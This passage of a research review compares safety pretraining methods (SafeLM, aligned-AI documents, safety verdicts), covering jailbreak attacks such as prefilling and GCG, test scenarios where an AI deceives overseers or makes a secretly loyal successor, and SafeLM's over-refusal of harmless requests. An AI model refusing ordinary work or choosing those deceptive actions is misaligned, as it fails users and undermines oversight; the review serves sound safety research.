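| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6 | 43.5 |
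| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 | not reported |
| Plus moral education texts | 23.0 | 42.9 |

The paper's text gives 20.0% for the last attack success rate, but both of its charts show 23.0%. The 23.0% figure also matches SafeLM's result with ordinary decoding, so these improvements apparently don't depend on SafeBeam.

Filtering alone made the model easier to attack. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text has no opportunity to learn how to respond to it. With only one run of each kind, the five-point increase could be due to chance. But Sam and colleagues also found that their least safe base models were the ones trained only on safe pages, which makes chance less likely.

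Rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points compared with filtering alone, and refusal dialogues lowered it by another 8.5. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but by their own figures it contributed the least, 2.1 points according to the chart or 5.1 according to the text. The rate was lowest with moral education because they added it last, on top of the other data. Its contribution might have been larger if they had added it before the refusals, since the two kinds of text teach much the same lesson.

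These changes seem to have reduced the model's general capability little, if at all. Its average score on the general tests hardly changed, although individual scores did. The full set of changes lowered the score on GSM8K from 7.0% to 4.7% and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 35.2% to 33.3%. A gain of about three points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, helped offset these losses. If rewriting still dropped details, as it had in the early attempts, that could explain some loss of factual recall.

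Two of the nine tests were also too hard for models of this size. On CommonsenseQA, where random guessing scores 20%, all four models scored between 18.8% and 20.9%. On MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, they scored between 27.1% and 28.8%. The models had little ability to lose on either test, so these tests would miss damage that might show up in a larger model.

### When the safety data should start

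Sam and colleagues varied when safety data entered pretraining while keeping the model size, token budget and safety data the same. They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and other changes at the start of pretraining, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Models trained only on safe pages until these changes began.

| Start of safety data | Average capability (%) |
|---|---|
| 0% of pretraining | 37.2 |
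| 20% | 36.7 |
| 60% | 35.6 |
| Never (safe pages throughout) | 36.1 |

The earliest start gave the highest score, but the pattern isn't consistent, because starting at 60% was worse than never starting at all. The whole range is only 1.6 points, and some of these tests also had scores near chance. Each pretraining run occupied 32 GPUs for about a week, so repeating the runs to measure chance variation would have been expensive. The safest reading is that early safety data did no visible harm to capability. (Sam and colleagues averaged a different set of scores from Maini and colleagues, so the two averages are not comparable.)

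The baseline model is trained on safe pages, whereas most developers would use ordinary web data. This difference probably matters little for capability, since Maini and colleagues found almost the same average score with safe pages (42.7%) as with the original data (42.8%). It matters more for safety. Their full set of changes lowered the attack success rate by 20.8 points compared with safe pages, but by only 15.8 points compared with the original data. The benefits that Sam and colleagues report would probably also shrink if measured against standard pretraining.

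The best time to start adding safety data depended on the decoding method. With ordinary decoding, the base and safety-tuned models were safest when the data started at 20% or 60% of pretraining, and starting at about 20% worked best after mathematics training. With SafeBeam, models that saw safety data from the beginning were the safest at all three stages: before safety tuning, after it, and after mathematics training.

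It makes sense that SafeBeam would benefit most from an early start, because the model then has more time to associate the marker with unsafe text. Sam and colleagues tested for this association with a linear probe, a simple classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe using only the model's internal activations. The probe worked best on models trained with the marker from the start, but the differences were small. Scores ranged from roughly 0.79 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

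Stronger attacks changed the order again. With SafeBeam, models that started at 20% or 60% resisted much better than the model that started at 0%, but the start time made no noticeable difference with ordinary decoding.

Sam and colleagues conclude that starting earlier is generally better, but their results better support starting around 20% of the way through pretraining, unless the developer plans to use SafeBeam. Starting later would also save some of the rewriting, but not the scoring, because the first phase still needs a filter to find safe pages. They tested nothing between starting at 60% and not starting at all, so their results don't show whether a short midtraining stage would have been enough. They also used a broad definition of harm, and expect biological weapons, cybersecurity and the reliability of AI agents to each need further work.

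### The dispute over refusals

Maini and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 300 harmless requests from PHTest, a collection of requests that sound harmful or controversial. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was helpful, compliant but unhelpful, a partial refusal or a full refusal. SafeLM did at least as well as the model with standard pretraining, and they concluded that safety pretraining did not seem to increase over-refusal. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their introduction, where they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal and refer readers to the results section for details.

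A test with 300 requests could easily miss a modest effect. If about 80% of responses complied, for example, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about six percentage points.

Sam and colleagues tested the models on Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. With ordinary decoding, models that began seeing safety data 0% or 20% of the way through pretraining complied slightly more often than the others. The researchers suggest that models may learn more efficiently from high-quality synthetic text. With SafeBeam, models that began seeing safety data earlier refused slightly more often, but gave more helpful answers when they complied.

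Li and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion when they compared SafeLM with their own safety-verdict method. They also trained a baseline model with standard pretraining and safety tuning. All figures are percentages.

| Test | SafeLM | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful responses to 300 Alpaca requests | 88.7 | 93.7 |
| Responses preferred to an older OpenAI model's | 38.0 | 23.3 |
| IFEval, strict scoring | 13.1 | 27.4 |
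| Average on six general tests | 51.7 | 47.6 |

The Alpaca figures correspond to 266 helpful responses from SafeLM and 281 from the baseline, a difference of 15 requests. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.887 \times 0.113}{300} + \frac{0.937 \times 0.063}{300}} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 percentage points. The gap of 5 points is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 9.5 points. It is a little larger than sampling error would usually produce, but the true gap could be very small. Both models answered the same requests, so a comparison request by request would be more precise, but that requires the individual results.

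IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. SafeLM followed the instructions on 71 of 541 prompts and the baseline on 148. The gap is about six standard errors, so sampling error can't explain it.

Li and colleagues attribute the low IFEval score to severe over-refusal and give convincing examples of SafeLM refusing harmless requests. When a user asked for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, written in a Shakespearean style and without commas, the model answered that the style was inappropriate for such a trip. It also declined to write a diaper advertisement.

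But refusals probably explain only part of the gap. If they explained all of it, SafeLM would have to be refusing about half of the IFEval prompts that it could have completed. On Alpaca, only 11% of its responses were not counted as helpful, for any reason. SafeLM might refuse more often on IFEval, but it seems more likely that it is worse at following precise instructions.

The difference in refusals could come from fine-tuning, safety pretraining or both, because the two models were fine-tuned on different data. SafeLM was fine-tuned on Ultrachat, a collection of general conversations, and two safety datasets. The baseline was fine-tuned on half of the English part of Tulu 3, a broader mixture that contains the same two safety datasets, along with extra examples of recovering from an unsafe start. The models therefore got different amounts of practice at following instructions, and probably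 also at refusing.

SafeLM also had six times as many pretraining tokens as the baseline. Li and colleagues think this is why it scored higher on the general tests, and it may also be why a judge preferred its answers more often. But the extra pretraining is unlikely to have made SafeLM worse at following instructions or more prone to refuse. If anything, it may have made the drawbacks of safety pretraining look smaller than they are.

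The timing study is better evidence about the cause of over-refusal, because its models had the same fine-tuning and the same number of tokens. It found no increase in over-refusal with ordinary decoding. However, all of its models began with either safe pages or the full safety data, so it would miss any over-refusal that both cause relative to ordinary web text. Li and colleagues' test is more informative about SafeLM as released, which does refuse some requests it should answer. Together, the studies give no good reason to expect safety pretraining to reduce needless refusals, and they do not rule out a small increase.

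The trade-off is less attractive because SafeLM's attack success rate of 8.3% after the mathematics training depends on SafeBeam, which the PHTest comparison with standard pretraining does not appear to use. A developer therefore can't assume that SafeLM would achieve both the low attack success rate and the favourable refusal result.

### What the extra safety is worth in repairs

Sam and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much computing a repair takes. Pretraining one model took 32 H100 GPUs six to seven days, or about 5,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning took four of the same GPUs about four hours, or 16 GPU-hours. Repeating all of the fine-tuning, including the part unrelated to safety, would therefore take about 0.3% as much computing as pretraining. If safety pretraining increased pretraining computing by even 1%, it would have to prevent about three full repairs to save as much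 computing as it added.

After the mathematics training, SafeLM was far less safe than before, at 23.0%, or 8.3% with SafeBeam. A developer who wanted to bring that rate back near zero would have to do more safety training. SafeLM might need fewer examples than the standard model, but neither Maini and colleagues nor Sam and colleagues tested this.

Developers can also prevent some of the damage by adding relatively few examples to the later training data. Li and colleagues mixed in about 30 of each model's original fine-tuning examples, and Minder and colleagues used 3,000 safety examples for the same purpose. Maini and colleagues describe no such mixing in their mathematics test. Researchers could estimate the saving more fairly by giving the standard model and SafeLM the same small number of safety examples during later training and comparing how much safety each model kept.

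Safety pretraining also protects much less against someone who tries to remove a model's safeguards. When Li and colleagues trained SafeLM on harmful examples, its attack success rate rose above 75%, as did the baseline's. With SafeBeam, the rate was still above 60%. Li and colleagues counted even a tendency to comply as a successful attack, so these figures are not directly comparable with Maini and colleagues' results.

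Safety pretraining is most useful when nobody restores a model's safety after further training. A company that trains an open model on its own harmless data may not have the original safety examples, or may not realise that the model has become less safe. In that case, a model that complies with 23% of harmful requests is better than one that complies with 39%. But the developer who paid for the safer pretraining saves nothing, because the benefit goes to the company and the people its model might otherwise have harmed.

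## An experiment that adds documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining

SafeLM's safety data dealt with harmful content and harmful requests. Tice and colleagues instead tried to make models less likely to deceive their overseers or resist shutdown, by adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data. After post-training, a model trained with these documents throughout chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for a model with standard pretraining. It also lost 4.6 points on average across seven capability tests, although adding the documents late in training cut that loss to about two points.

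The web contains many stories and arguments about AI turning against people. A base model learns to continue such text, and developers later tell it that it is an AI assistant. If most of the AI systems in its training data scheme against their makers, it may predict that an AI assistant would scheme too. Tice's team calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. They reasoned that text about trustworthy AI might have the opposite effect.

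### Four versions of one model

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the models would be familiar with the format of the tests. The four main versions differed only in their text about AI:

- The unfiltered model had ordinary web data and represents standard pretraining.
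- The filtered model had the same data without most of the documents that mention AI.
- The misaligned-document model had the ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave.
- The aligned-document model had the ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both pretraining and midtraining.

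The filter used keywords to remove any document that named an AI company or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, and any document that mentioned a robot or similar entity together with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". It removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. Some documents it removed from the midtraining data had little to do with AI, such as a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. The team wanted to miss as few relevant documents as possible and considers a filter this crude unsuitable for commercial training.

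### The scenarios and their matching documents

Tice and colleagues measured misalignment with 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification, or make it appear faithful while being secretly loyal to the first AI's own values. The misaligned option is usually tempting because it offers power or freedom from oversight, which help with almost any goal.

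Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from texts about AI safety. It based 2,671 of them on articles and podcasts. For each of these, the team generated an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and acts well. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect extends to new scenarios.

The documents are written as research papers, news reports, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. Each explains why the AI acted as it did and why it rejected the alternative. In one film synopsis, an AI called Lumen designs its own successors and decides to give them good values instead of relying on containment. The writing instructions prohibited quoting the answer options word for word.

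The table gives the misalignment rates of the base models, in per cent.

| Base model | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned documents | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned documents | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Doing both lowered the rate on the matched scenarios to 4%, but this extra benefit mostly disappeared by the end of post-training. Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's authors, later wrote that this is why the paper did not make filtering one of its central recommendations.

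The 45% for standard pretraining is hard to interpret because a model that guessed would score 50%. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came first. The researchers presented every scenario in both orders, so this tendency pulls the rate towards 50% whatever the model would otherwise choose. Part of the improvement from 45% to 9% may therefore come from answering the questions more competently. Competence can't explain all of it, since adding misaligned documents at the very end of training raised the rate to 73.5%, far above the rate from guessing.

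### After identical post-training

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The researchers tested them with several system prompts, standing instructions placed before a conversation. The plain prompt in the table described the model only as an AI assistant, and the fuller prompt added that it was helpful, honest and harmless. The table shows misalignment rates on the matched scenarios, in per cent.

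| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 41 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| Misaligned documents | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| Aligned documents | 9 | 12 | 9 |

With the fuller prompt, the aligned-document model chose the misaligned action about 72% less often than the unfiltered model. On the held-out scenarios, the rates were 7% and 31%, respectively. The benefit of the documents persisted after this amount of post-training.

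Post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate only from 45% to 41% with the plain prompt, and it slightly raised the aligned-document model's rate. This is probably because the safety examples came from collections such as WildJailbreak, which teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and did not cover situations in which an AI could deceive its developers or copy itself to another server. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the safety data did not target the risks they measured.

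The experiment compares pretraining on documents about a specific problem with fine-tuning on a different one. A developer worried about deceptive AI would probably add examples of honest behaviour to the fine-tuning data, and those might have greatly lowered the unfiltered model's rate at little cost.

The experiment also can't show that aligned documents let a model get by with less fine-tuning, because every model received the full set of safety conversations (150,000 according to the team, though its breakdown by dataset adds up to about 110,000). The aligned-document model might have reached 9% without any of them. That would remove the need for this data on these scenarios, but the data seems to have had little effect on them anyway. It was presumably also teaching the models to refuse harmful requests, and nothing suggests that documents about honest AI could replace it for that purpose.

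Ordinary training can also reach similar rates. The team ran its test on OLMo 2 7B, an open model of about the same size that was trained without these documents. It chose the misaligned action in 8% of the matched scenarios with the fuller prompt, and it scored far higher on the capability tests. This is not a controlled comparison, because OLMo 2 trained on much more text and had different post-training. But it suggests that the 34% baseline is partly due to a small training budget and simple post-training, and that a commercial developer would gain less from adding the documents.

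The strangest result in the table is that the misaligned-document model started with the worst rate of the four and ended with a rate well below the unfiltered model's. It did better than the unfiltered model with every prompt the researchers tried. Its rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still training on the same proportion of misaligned documents. The researchers found no obvious error in the set-up and have no clear explanation.

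With the fuller prompt, the aligned-document model beat the unfiltered model by 24 percentage points, and the misaligned-document model beat the unfiltered model by 13. About half of the advantage thus also appeared in a model whose documents described the opposite behaviour. Detailed discussion of these dilemmas may help a model learn good behaviour in post-training, whether the AI in the documents behaves well or badly. The misaligned-document model's gain could also be a peculiarity of one training run, because models that got misaligned documents only late in training finished at 42–43%, above the unfiltered model.

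### Adding the documents late

Documents added late in training are easier to revise, so Tice and colleagues trained two more aligned-document models with a tenth as much synthetic text, about 500 million tokens. One was trained on this text during midtraining. For the other, they took the finished unfiltered base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half from aligned documents and half repeated from midtraining.

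The table shows misalignment rates on the matched scenarios and average capability after post-training, all in per cent. I recomputed the averages from the individual test scores.

| When the documents were added | Base model | Plain prompt | Fuller prompt | Average capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 | 49.3 |
| Throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 20.2 | 13.8 | 47.1 |
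| After midtraining | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 | 47.4 |

Before post-training, models that received the documents later had lower misalignment rates. Much of that advantage disappeared after post-training. With the plain prompt, the misalignment rate rose from under 1% to 14% in the model that received the documents last, but by only three points in the model that received them throughout. A base model's misalignment rate is therefore a poor guide to the finished assistant's, at least when the documents are the last thing the model trained on.

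Even so, the cheapest version, which added documents only after midtraining, did nearly as well as the most expensive, which added them throughout. With the fuller prompt, the results were 9.4% and 9.3%. Adding documents throughout was slightly better on the held-out scenarios (7.1% against 8.7%) and with the other prompts. A developer would need to value those small differences highly to use ten times as many documents and lose an extra 2.7 points of capability.

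It's odd that midtraining did worse than either alternative after post-training, since it used as much synthetic text as the last version and came at an intermediate point in training. Each version was run only once, so the order of the three could easily change on a repeat. It is safer to conclude that all three kept a large advantage over the unfiltered model. Even 500 million tokens may be more than necessary, because misalignment rates typically settled near their final level early in midtraining.

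A reader of an early draft guessed that the content of the documents mattered more than when they were added, and asked the team to try adding them to an ordinary model after pretraining. The results from the late versions mostly support that guess. The team replied that it still makes practical sense to add documents before post-training, because the last steps of training are valuable for building capability and later fine-tuning tends to erode what came before. The team also hopes that a model with a good starting point will be less likely to acquire a bad goal early in post-training and then pretend to be aligned to keep it, but it did not test this.

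### What happened to capability

The researchers tested capability after post-training. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Unfiltered | Documents throughout | Midtraining only | After midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
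| IFEval (precise instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE (letters and spelling) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49.3 | 44.7 | 47.1 | 47.4 |

Tice and colleagues report a loss of at most four points, which is the difference between the rounded averages, 49 and 45. Calculated from the individual scores, the loss is 4.6 points. Ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered the score of Sun and colleagues' Qwen model by a similar amount, 5.1 points, on a different set of tests. The loss in Tice and colleagues' experiment is in addition to any loss from safety fine-tuning, because all their models went through it.

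The team also writes that MMLU scores remain largely consistent. This is roughly true of the model trained on the documents throughout, which lost two points, but both late versions lost six. Sampling error can't explain a six-point drop, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions and the error on the difference is only around 0.6 points.

One proposed explanation is that the developers of the web dataset had tuned its mix of text to do well on MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so adding almost anything else would lower those scores. This fits the results for the model trained with the documents throughout, which lost 32 points across all seven tests, 29 of them on those four. If that explanation is right, a developer could recover some of the loss by tuning the mix again with the documents included.

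Another suggested explanation is that adding documents throughout pretraining also changed the order of the other data, which can make scores fluctuate. This can't explain the late versions' scores, because those versions started from the same pretrained model as the unfiltered version.

Results from the other models in the experiment complicate both explanations. PIQA scores were nearly the same with misaligned and aligned documents at each stage: 54% and 55% when added throughout, 58% for both in midtraining, and 63% for both afterwards. This suggests that the PIQA loss came from adding this type of text, whatever behaviour it described. MMLU scores, however, stayed at 52–53% with late misaligned documents and at 52% with late aligned documents on filtered data. Only late aligned documents on unfiltered data produced the six-point drop, and I can't see why that combination would differ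 from the others.

Individual test scores also varied a lot between similar models. Adding aligned documents throughout the filtered data did not lower the PIQA score but cut GSM8K from 35% to 24%. Each model was trained only once because of the expense, so nobody knows how much such scores vary by chance. The error bars on the misalignment rates cover only different wordings and orderings of the questions. The team cites research suggesting that pretraining is fairly stable from run to run, but swings of ten points on single tests are a reason for caution.

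The averages are probably more reliable. When documents were added late to filtered data, the average was between 0.1 points lower and 0.6 points higher than the filtered model's, so the loss of about two points on unfiltered data may not be typical. Adding documents throughout training lowered the average in all three cases, by 4.6 points for aligned documents on unfiltered data, 3.3 for misaligned documents, and 1.1 for aligned documents on filtered data. It seems likely that adding documents throughout training lowers the average slightly, while adding them late may lower it little or not at all.

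### Over-refusal and further training

None of the experiments measured over-refusal. The stable IFEval scores are mildly reassuring, because a model that often refused ordinary instructions would score badly, as SafeLM did. But documents like these could make a model unhelpful in another way. In many of the scenarios, the aligned choice is to report to a supervisor or wait for approval. In one, an AI running critical infrastructure should defer to its operators even though it is probably right and deferring causes a two-hour delay. A model that learned this too broadly might ask permission for routine work, which neither IFEval nor a standard refusal test would detect.

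To test whether the benefit lasts, the researchers trained the finished models further on 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training, whatever their pretraining data. The aligned-document model therefore still had a lower rate than the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model did not get worse, so alignment pretraining did not prevent any damage that would have needed repair.

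An early draft reported the opposite. In a shorter run of about 120 million tokens, models with standard pretraining appeared to return to their base-model rates, while aligned models held steady or improved. The effect disappeared with more data and a slightly different mix, and the team said it had mostly been "reading tea leaves" at first.

This differs from the SafeLM result, where mathematics training undid most of the safety tuning. The two tests measured different things, and refusals of harmful requests may be more fragile than choices in these scenarios. Tice and colleagues did not measure attack success rates, so their models may have become easier to misuse without their misalignment rates changing.

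Adding documents about well-behaved AI gave no consistent protection against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and no type of pretraining was consistently better. After the financial training, the model pretrained with documents about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

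O'Brien has since described follow-up work in which documents explain away misbehaviour that may appear later in a model's training. He called the results modestly positive and the method "not production-ready yet". For now, a developer who expects risky data in later fine-tuning would still have to pay for other safeguards.

The failure does ease some draft readers' worry that a strong tendency towards good behaviour would hide problems. At present, a model that learns to cheat in one area often starts behaving badly elsewhere too, which alerts its developers. The aligned-document model still showed this wider bad behaviour.

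### How far the effect reaches

The pretraining data included thousands of documents written for each matched scenario, so measuring misalignment on those scenarios is close to testing the model on material it has studied. The held-out scenarios are a better test, but they are not fully independent, because a single model wrote both sets and both cover deception, power-seeking and resistance to oversight. Several readers of the draft suspected that this similarity explained much of the effect.

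An experiment with fiction supports their suspicion. Tice and colleagues tried midtraining on classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI (one gave Huckleberry Finn a steadfast AI companion), and on new stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both did much worse than the main documents. Tice and colleagues accept that the main documents' similarity to the test may be the main reason, but they also point out that most of the words in a story are about plot and scenery, and relatively few are about how an AI should behave. They could separate the two explanations by writing documents that discuss AI behavior as densely as the main ones but cover situations unrelated to the test.

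OpenAI tested the same documents on larger models and in more realistic settings. It trained models the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of either the aligned or the misaligned documents, then gave them reasoning training. The aligned documents still helped on the original scenarios, but by less, and all the models did well. In chat tests, the two kinds of document usually led to similar results, and models trained on either kind did at least as well as models trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the models did not differ significantly on average.

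The OpenAI researchers suggest that any discussion of alignment may make the subject more prominent and so help a model learn good behaviour in later training. That would also fit the surprising improvement in Tice's model trained on documents about misaligned AI. The OpenAI researchers found no significant loss on tests of science and programming, so it may be possible to add the documents to larger models' training without much loss of ability, but they also had difficulty finding a benefit in realistic use. They tried only one amount of data at one point in training, and adding more documents or adding them earlier might work better.

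Some critics doubt that documents can help at all with the most serious form of misalignment. They argue that a capable AI with its own goals would seek power because power is useful, whether or not it had read about an AI doing so. One reply in the same discussion was that removing imitated power-seeking would at least make the other kind easier to recognise, and that starting reinforcement learning with a better-behaved model might delay the discovery of harmful strategies. Two-choice questions put to a small model can't settle this, and the team says its models aren't capable of sophisticated deception.

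A forum discussion titled *Alignment pretraining could backfire* suggests that a more capable model might recognise the documents as fabricated and react badly. One participant replies that the model would have to notice this during pretraining, which seems unlikely, or recall the documents in detail much later. By then it would have trained on many other synthetic texts and would have little reason to single these out. The participant adds that the documents would already have served their purpose if they had given the model a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

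## Experiments that compare alignment in pretraining, in fine-tuning and in both

Alignment pretraining would save a developer money if it reduced the later training needed. Tice and colleagues couldn't test this, because all their models had the same post-training. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues varied both stages by putting short safety verdicts into the pretraining text, the fine-tuning text, both or neither. Verdicts in pretraining alone had no effect. When the fine-tuning text also had verdicts, adding them to pretraining cut the success rate of one attack from 17.7% to 7.5%. In this experiment, alignment pretraining made fine-tuning more effective but could not replace it.

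### Substitutes and complements

In a two-by-two design, let $r_{00}$ be the rate of bad behaviour with neither kind of alignment, $r_{10}$ the rate with pretraining alone, $r_{01}$ with fine-tuning alone, and $r_{11}$ with both. The interaction is

$$I = (r_{11} - r_{01}) - (r_{10} - r_{00})$$

The interaction $I$ is the change that alignment pretraining makes to a fine-tuned model minus the change it makes to a model without fine-tuning. If $I$ is positive, the two stages can partly substitute for each other. If it is negative, they are complements, meaning each works better when the other is present. The hypothetical rates used earlier (60%, 30%, 20% and 10%) give an interaction of +20 percentage points.

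If alignment pretraining can substitute for fine-tuning, a developer may be able to cut some fine-tuning. Dropping it altogether makes sense only if pretraining alone brings the rate of misaligned behavior low enough. If the two stages are complements, the developer has to pay for both but gets a safer model.

### Verdicts in both stages

Li and colleagues call their method Safety Reflection Pretraining. It works as follows:

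1. Split each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words, keeping sentences whole where possible.
2. Have a small safety classifier, with 0.6 billion parameters, judge each segment.
3. Insert the verdict after the segment. An unsafe verdict also names the type of harm, such as violence, and an end-of-text marker follows it so that the model learns to stop there.
4. Treat the answers in the fine-tuning data the same way, and begin each answer with a verdict on the user's request.

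The finished model writes these verdicts itself, so if an attacker tricks it into starting a harmful answer, it can still label the first few sentences unsafe and stop.

The main models have 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests they complied with under three attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of the model's reply. GCG is an automated search for a string of odd-looking text that, when added to a request, makes the model comply. AdvBench and DirectHarm4 are collections of harmful requests.

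| Where the verdicts were | Prefilling | GCG on AdvBench | GCG on DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2 | 35.7 | 21.2 |
| Pretraining only | 65.5 | 60.2 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Both stages | 7.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Under the prefilling attack, verdicts in pretraining alone raised the compliance rate by 1.2 points. When fine-tuning also had verdicts, adding them to pretraining lowered the rate by 10.2 points, so the interaction is −11.4 points. Verdicts in fine-tuning alone lowered the rate by 46.6 points, which is most of the reduction from using both. If the two effects had been additive, the model with verdicts in both stages would have complied with 18.9% of requests instead of 7.5%.

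The prefilling test has 330 requests. If we treat the results as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 15 points for the 10.2-point drop and about −20 to −3 points for the interaction. These intervals don't account for chance differences between training runs. But the interaction is also negative under the GCG attacks (−30.3 and −3.2 points) and when the effects are measured as proportions. Under prefilling, pretraining verdicts raised the rate by 2% on their own and cut it by 58% when combined with fine-tuning verdicts.

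All four models, including the one in the top row that the paper labels "no alignment", had ordinary safety fine-tuning with examples of refusals and of recovering from an unsafe start. The experiment therefore shows what verdicts add to ordinary safety training at each stage, but not what would happen if a developer dropped safety fine-tuning altogether.

### Why pretraining failed on its own

The pretraining did have an effect before fine-tuning. On a test where base models complete harmful passages, verdicts lowered the attack success rate from 9.9% to 2.9%. The benefit then disappeared when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary answers. Li and colleagues put this down to the difference between the two kinds of text, and that seems right: a model that learns from many answers without verdicts will stop writing verdicts, and this method depends on writing them. (It doesn't explain why the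 success rate of GCG on AdvBench rose from 35.7% to 60.2%.)

The comments that Minder and colleagues put into pretraining likewise needed matching fine-tuning data to improve responses to moral dilemmas.

The negative interaction is therefore partly built into the method. Alignment pretraining that doesn't depend on a special format could behave differently, as it did when Tice and colleagues used documents about well-behaved AI. Their results form a rough two-by-two comparison if all of post-training counts as the second factor. The misalignment rate was 45% for the standard base model, 9% for the base model trained with the aligned documents, 34% after post-training alone and 9% with both. The documents lowered the rate by 36 points before post-training and by 25 points after it, so the interaction is +11 points.

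Tice and colleagues' safety data didn't target these behaviours, so there was little fine-tuning effect for the documents to replace, even though the result looks like substitution. The documents cut the rate by about four fifths before post-training and by nearly three quarters after it, which is close to what two independent effects would produce.

The answer can also depend on which behaviour the test measures. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from zero to 60%. At every share, the models with comments from the start of pretraining did best on tests of values. Extra safety examples barely changed those scores, so examples of this kind couldn't replace the comments for improving values. Both the comments and the safety examples improved resistance to attacks. The comments may come closer to replacing the safety examples, although even the fine-tuning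 data with no safety examples had been rewritten to suit the persona.

### What the extra practice added

Pretraining covers far more subjects than fine-tuning, so it can give a model a wider range of verdicts to learn from. Li and colleagues found that including verdicts in both stages mainly improved the model's judgment. The model trained this way recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the model trained on verdicts only in fine-tuning. It was also less likely to stop writing verdicts under attack.

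More fine-tuning might have closed some of this gap. Li and colleagues used only half of their fine-tuning mixture because they worried that heavy fine-tuning would hide the effect of pretraining. That choice is sensible for detecting an effect, but the result is a poor guide to what a developer would gain from alignment pretraining, since the developer could use the other half. A fairer test would be to give the fine-tuning-only model more examples until it did equally well, then compare the costs.

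Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and using verdicts in both pretraining and fine-tuning gave the lowest attack success rate at every size. However, among the models given verdicts only in fine-tuning, larger ones were better at recognising unsafe text quickly. Li and colleagues suggest that a larger model might get most of the benefit from verdicts in only the later part of pretraining, which would reduce the cost of preparing them.

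### Capability and refusals

The model with verdicts in both stages had nearly as much general ability as the model with verdicts in neither stage.

| Test | Verdicts in both stages (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average on six general tests | 46.8 | 47.6 |
| Helpful responses to 300 Alpaca requests | 96.0 | 93.7 |
| IFEval, strict scoring | 28.1 | 27.4 |

The six general tests have several hundred to several thousand questions each, so the standard error of the 0.8-point loss is roughly 0.75 points. The loss could easily be chance, but a true loss of two points would also fit the data. On Alpaca, the difference is 288 helpful responses against 281, with a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +6 points. The method doesn't appear to increase over-refusal on everyday requests, but showing that it reduces over-refusal would require a larger test.

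Everyday requests are also unlikely to trigger a false alarm. But on a harder set of responses, about 5.1% of those flagged by the model trained with verdicts in both stages were safe, compared with 2.3% for the model trained with verdicts only in fine-tuning. A false alarm ends the answer, so someone asking about poisons for a legitimate reason could be cut off more often. Li and colleagues didn't test helpfulness on requests of that kind.

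The capability comparison also leaves out the model with verdicts only in fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the pretraining verdicts preserve ability, reduce it or make no difference. The two-by-two comparison is complete only for safety, where a second set of verdicts adds 10 points of attack resistance. A developer can't weigh that gain against any loss of capability.

### When someone else controls the fine-tuning

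Li and colleagues trained their models further on school mathematics. The model with verdicts in both pretraining and fine-tuning kept an attack success rate of zero on DirectHarm4, and the model with verdicts only in fine-tuning also remained robust. Pretraining verdicts made a clear difference only after training on harmful examples, which quickly erased what the fine-tuning-only model had learned from its verdicts.

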